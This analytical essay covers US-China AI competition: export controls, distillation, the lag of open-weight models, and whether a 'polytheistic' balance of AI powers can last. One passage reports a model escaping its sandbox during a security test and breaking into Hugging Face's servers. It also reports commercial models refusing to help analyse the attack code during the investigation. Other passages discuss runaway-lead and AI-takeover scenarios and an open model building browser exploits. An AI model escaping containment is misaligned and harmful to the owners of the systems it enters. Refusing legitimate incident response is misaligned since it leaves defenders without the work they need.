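Huang's main objection is about which chips the world's software will run on. DeepSeek's models currently run well on American hardware. If DeepSeek instead designed them for Huawei's chips, anyone who wanted the best performance from a free Chinese model would have a reason to buy from Huawei. In the April 2026 interview in *dwarkesh jensen case for chips china transcript* (2026), Huang, who has a commercial interest because he sells chips, called the day DeepSeek launches on Huawei first "a horrible outcome for our nation". Srinivasan's account of free models is similar, except that in his account they help sell robots rather than chips.

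Others argue that the export controls created a Chinese competitor. Kumar (2025) writes in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* that the controls only pushed China to build its own AI hardware. Fortune (2026) suggested in March that they "may have jump-started" Chinese self-reliance, with Huawei's processors as partial substitutes for Nvidia's best chips.

The timing is a problem for this argument. In CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, a senior American official says that on a scale of one to ten China's determination to remove American technology from its chip supply was "already an eleven" before October 2022, so the later rules can't have caused it. CSIS, however, traces much of China's effort to an earlier export control, in April 2018, when the United States cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE for illegally selling equipment with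 American chips to Iran. This history supports Pilkington's point about incentives, but it also implies that lifting the 2022 rules wouldn't undo the damage.

Beijing's behaviour supports the same conclusion. In September 2025 it told China's large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, including ones that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell. The security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch, in ChinaTalk's *Trump to Sell H200s to China*, calls it "ridiculous" to think that America could make China dependent on its technology. The Chinese government does seem determined to support Huawei, whatever Nvidia is allowed to offer.

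American policy has also changed too often to show clearly which side is right. In April 2025 the government banned sales of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Huang personally lobbied Trump to drop the ban, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips. By August the government was allowing sales in return for a 15% fee (Miller, Heim and Schneider, 2025), and in December Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200. Throughout, China had strong reasons to build its own chips but kept getting some American ones. Rhodium Group expects this pattern to continue and thinks policy will most likely fall between deal-making and firm enforcement.

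### Distillation

A Chinese company without enough chips can also learn from models others have trained. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks, according to the November 2026 Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Developers everywhere use distillation, and it isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

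Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the question.

Distillation is hard to stop partly because it is cheap. If each of the 800,000 worked answers used to train DeepSeek's small models ran to 5,000 tokens, the same number from OpenAI's o1 would have cost about $240,000 at its January 2025 list price. OpenAI hid most of o1's intermediate steps, so a copier would have learned less from its answers than from R1's, but the price would hardly have deterred anyone. Chip controls don't prevent distillation, because the chips that produce the answers stay in America. But a laboratory that mainly distils needs someone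 else to keep building stronger models, and if free copies stopped American companies from recovering their costs, there would be less to copy.

### Controls on models

In June 2026 the US government extended export controls to finished models, with an order limiting foreigners' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order didn't last, but it showed foreign customers that Washington could restrict their access to American closed models, a risk Pilkington had described for chips. No government can do the same to weights that a customer has already downloaded, and Gordon's report presented the episode as an opportunity for open-source AI.

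A month later the Trump administration was considering the opposite measure, a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Fortune (2026) gives two motives, preventing a crippling cyberattack and preserving the American lead, which Kimi K3 had made more urgent. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he didn't support a ban, although it would have reduced his company's competition. In a statement to Axios, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, warned against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria" and companies that use regulation to protect themselves (*Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). More than 200 startups and investors formed a Little Tech Alliance and wrote to the administration opposing a ban, according to Newcomer.

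The startups were worried about their costs. At June 2026 prices, a company that used 10 billion output tokens a month would have paid $500,000 for Claude Fable 5 and about $35,000 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A ban would take the cheaper option away from American companies but not from their foreign competitors, much as a tariff on parts does. A ban might still be justified if the models were dangerous enough, but attackers abroad would keep their copies.

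Beijing may restrict exports as well. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 more technologies. The draft would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) counts 23 of the 40 as AI technologies. If the final rules covered model weights, Chinese companies would need permission to publish their best models. Foreign companies that had built products on those models would then have the same reason to look for alternatives that Srinivasan saw in America's chip controls in 2022.

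## How Chinese open models fit the idea of polytheistic AI

Chinese limits on publishing model weights would also weaken Srinivasan's case that no single AI will rule the world, because that case relies partly on free models. In his 2025 essay *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, he writes that "there is no AGI, there are many AGIs". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work. Monotheistic AI would be one all-powerful model. Srinivasan thinks the evidence points to polytheistic AI, since many factions have built models of similar strength and none has a huge lead. He therefore expects a balance of power between "human/AI fusions", or groups of people who work with their own models.

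He had already used the religious comparison in December 2023, in *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, an interview with Nathan Labenz on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. He argued that people who fear a single AI have unknowingly modeled it on the vengeful God of the Bible. He preferred the Greek and Indian picture of many gods, though he expected the balance of power among them to involve a "war of the gods".

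In July 2025 he discussed the essay with Martin Casado and Erik Torenberg on Andreessen Horowitz's podcast. *Balaji Srinivasan* (2025), a summary of the conversation, describes a "balkanized and continuous" development of AI in which each culture has its own. Small examples of this in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) include a Māori broadcaster that builds its own speech models and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model, but neither is strong enough to balance a superpower.

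The argument is that no faction can dominate the rest, because several have models of similar strength and none is improving so much faster that the others can't catch up. Measurements can show whether the models are similar in strength and whether any faction is pulling ahead, but the conclusion also depends on whatever else makes a faction powerful, such as chips, factories and armies.

### How far apart the models are

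*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the capability gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It took an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, and counted back to the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

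The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release and Kimi K3 was 95, so the leading Chinese releases have moved closer to the American frontier.

They are further behind in cybersecurity, which matters more for a balance of power because it includes the ability to attack. In October, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry made the same kind of comparison for Epoch AI, using an index of cybersecurity skill, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model on the index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly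 older Chinese models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Scores on public tests may overstate how good open models are, because developers can tune a model to the questions or accidentally train it on the answers. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Interconnects adds that an average over many tests can hide a very large difference on one of them.

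Another reason for caution is that Raschka's method counts only models the public can use, and companies may reach a score in private long before they release anything. The real gap therefore also depends on which side waits longer. If an American company used a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company waited one month, the real gap would be three months longer than the public one. Outsiders don't know these delays, but the American companies have more to gain from waiting, because rivals can't learn from a model they can't use.

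Even so, a gap of three to ten months is small enough to support Srinivasan's description of the present. Whether it is small enough to preserve peace, or at least a balance of power, depends on how fast the leading models are improving.

### Whether a short lead could become decisive

Labenz raised the main objection in 2023. He doubted that Srinivasan's analysis of rival states would still apply if AI became as capable as an exceptional person and was then easy to copy without limit. Srinivasan answered that this situation was his polytheistic scenario, because a human would still be typing the instructions.

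That reply is weakest if AI speeds up AI research. A laboratory with a slightly better model could use it to build the next one sooner, and its lead would grow with every round. Dave Blundin made this argument when Srinivasan appeared on the Moonshots podcast in August 2025. According to the listener's notes in *Balaji on the State of AI/AGI, Bitcoin and America’s Incoming Collapse*, Blundin said that AI companies were diverting computing power from consumer products to improving their own models, and that it would be clear in five or six months whether this produced a single winner. Srinivasan replied that no sudden takeoff had happened and that the leading models kept overtaking one another by narrow margins. In December 2025, about two months before Blundin's period ended, a Chinese model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best publicly available models.

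A steady gap in months can still hide a growing gap in ability. Mozilla estimated from data by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that open models were about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they could complete, where length means the time a person would need. For closed models that length doubled every 5.5 months. A lead of 4.4 months therefore let them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.7, times as long. The same lead would be worth far more if progress sped up, even if the followers sped up too and stayed exactly 4.4 months behind:

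| Time the leaders need to double their ability | Advantage from a 4.4-month lead |
|---|---|
| 5.5 months (Mozilla's estimate) | 1.7 times |
| 2 months | 4.6 times |
| 1 month | 21 times |
| 2 weeks | about 760 times |

There are signs that progress is speeding up. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. From these data, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, whereas the usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably bring a great many further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

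If ability had sped up by the same factor, a three-month lead would now mean as large a gap in ability as a 21-month lead did before. That is a large assumption, because better prediction doesn't translate into ability at a fixed rate. The Chinese companies also seem to have kept up, at least on public tests. But part of their speed may come from distilling American models, and an American company could end that by keeping its best model for its own researchers. Outsiders would then have trouble seeing a runaway lead until it was large.

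Limits on computing power are the best reply to this objection. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, uses the same two labels and considers a world of many powers more likely. On this view, extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build, and rivals only slightly behind will catch up before the leader's improvements compound very far. Weaker powers can also form coalitions against a leader. Millidge does not consider such a world safe, because competition among AIs could erode human values.

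AI researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and the supply of chips grows more slowly than ideas might. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter doubles about every nine months. They also report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A chip shortage slows everyone, but it slows China most, so it does more to preserve the balance among American companies than the balance between the United States and China.

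Srinivasan suggested on Moonshots that the computing power a model uses to answer questions may come to matter more than the power used to train it, a "massive shift in who's going to win". That would also favour whoever has the most chips.

His own replies rely more on physical constraints. He told Labenz that an AI could not survive without people unless it controlled enough robots to mine ore, build data centres and defend them. Human followers, unlike drones, could desert it. These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could rule alone, but they are less reassuring about a government or company with a runaway lead, which would already have people and could buy drones. Srinivasan needs to address that case because his theory is about combinations of people and AI.

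Such a leader would still have to turn better software into weapons and factories, which would slow it down, and China is very good at manufacturing. China might therefore be strong enough to resist even if America had a large lead in models. That would be a balance of power based more on industry than on similarly capable models.

### A rival that supplies the open models

China was Srinivasan's simplest reason for expecting more than one AI. In 2023 he pointed out that Beijing likes to have its own version of every important American technology, under its own control. He therefore expected American and Chinese AIs "at a minimum", with an Indian one to follow.

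He described three poles at the time: American technology, Chinese technology, and a global group, which he linked to Bitcoin, that would obey neither government. He expected Chinese AI to be "ultra centralized", with more monitoring and less privacy. He expected free AI to come from the global group, which could ignore copyright and train on every book and Hollywood film, perhaps on servers in India.

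By August 2025 he was describing China and the internet as two rising powers. In his view, China had everything physical, such as manufacturing and drones, and the internet had everything digital, including AI, cryptocurrency and media. He thought the United States couldn't beat China by imitating it and should rely on the internet's strengths, such as free speech and decentralization.

The division doesn't fit AI very well, because most of the important open models on the internet now come from China. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight releases from January 2025 to August 2026. Nine are Chinese, and the tenth is OpenAI's gpt-oss. Only two of the eight it lists from 2023 and 2024 are Chinese, and it lists no Indian models from any year. In his essay, Srinivasan cites the many good open models on their way as one reason to think AI spreads power out. Much of his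 decentralized world would therefore run on models from China, which he regards as a centralized state and the West's strongest competitor.

Chinese open models are consistent with polytheistic AI as long as the weights work for whoever holds them. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped its sandbox during a security test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. The commercial models Hugging Face first used to investigate refused to process the attack code. The company finished the investigation with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines without anyone's permission.

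Attackers don't need permission either. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users.

If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing, existing copies of their models would keep working but would no longer improve. Srinivasan does not appear to have addressed this possibility. Little would change at first, because Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain the best open-weight model. Any better one would have to come from developers who are further behind. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed the closed frontier by 177 days, nearly twice as far as Kimi. Amazon released Ergo only on 1 December, and one release doesn't show that the company will keep publishing open-weight models. If nobody published anything better,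 Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about 15 months behind the closed frontier by December 2027.

A cut-off would also affect many existing products. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, published by Andreessen Horowitz, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026. The firm invests in American AI companies and wants Washington to support open models.

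### Censorship and the number of powers

Srinivasan is probably right that people abroad can get around a Chinese model's open refusals, since fine-tuning can teach it to discuss Tiananmen Square. Subtler bias is harder to remove because someone has to notice it first. Willison observes that Qwen 3 has built-in opinions about Taiwan, and that without the training data nobody can rule out that a model adds security holes to the code it writes. Interconnects said in early 2025 that there was "absolutely no evidence" of such sabotage. A community that wants an AI with its own values can therefore change a Chinese model a good deal, but it can't be sure that no hidden biases or security holes remain.

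The number of independent AI powers depends on the situation. A customer can choose among DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, which compete hard with one another. In a conflict, Beijing could give all of them the same order, and its draft export controls may let it stop all of them from publishing. Washington has comparable power over American companies, as its June 2026 order against Anthropic showed, so a conflict could reduce the number of independent powers to two.

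A third bloc could run the weights it had already downloaded, but only on the roughly 18% of the world's AI computing power outside the United States and China. Two rival blocs would still disprove monotheistic AI, but they would look more like the Cold War than a world in which each culture has its own AI.

Open weights make a clearer difference to another kind of decentralization, ownership by individuals. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls them the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, and compares the choice to being a free yeoman or a corporate serf.

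### Ball's argument that open weights lead to state AI

Dean Ball of OpenAI believes that open weights will eventually give governments more power over AI. In a post of 17 July 2026, which onusoz (2026) reposted in full, he argued that open weights discourage investment in computing power. He thinks that if companies can't earn back the cost of a frontier model, the state will have to pay and AI will become a "digital public infrastructure", which he calls "full AI communism". He recalls that when he worked in government, "accelerationists", people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, lobbied him to support a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Startups would have trained models there at a subsidy and then given them away.

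Ball and Srinivasan agree that free models can make AI software unprofitable. But if Ball is right about the consequences, most of the many AI "gods" would belong to governments, and the global group that obeys neither Washington nor Beijing would depend on those governments' willingness to share them.

Coin Center, which campaigns for cryptocurrency, replied that free software such as Linux destroyed its competitors' margins without bringing communism. Ball answered that frontier AI needs far more capital. Coin Center responded that the internet also needed enormous investment in cables and data centres, yet its protocols stayed free and the profits moved to infrastructure and services. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also argues that Ball misunderstands how markets create value.

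The internet comparison is imperfect because the expensive part of an open-weight model is what the developer gives away. Internet protocols were cheap to write, and the companies that laid the expensive cables could charge for using them. The comparison works better for companies such as Alibaba and Amazon, which can publish a model and charge for the computers that run it. They could fund open models without state money, as long as selling computing power brings in enough to cover the training.

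Distillation may also make open models look cheaper to develop than they are, since they could be "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", as *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* puts it.

The investment Ball worries about has so far kept growing despite free Chinese models. The computing capacity the world adds each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, the period in which Chinese companies released most of those models. Investors may still pull back if the closed companies' losses continue.
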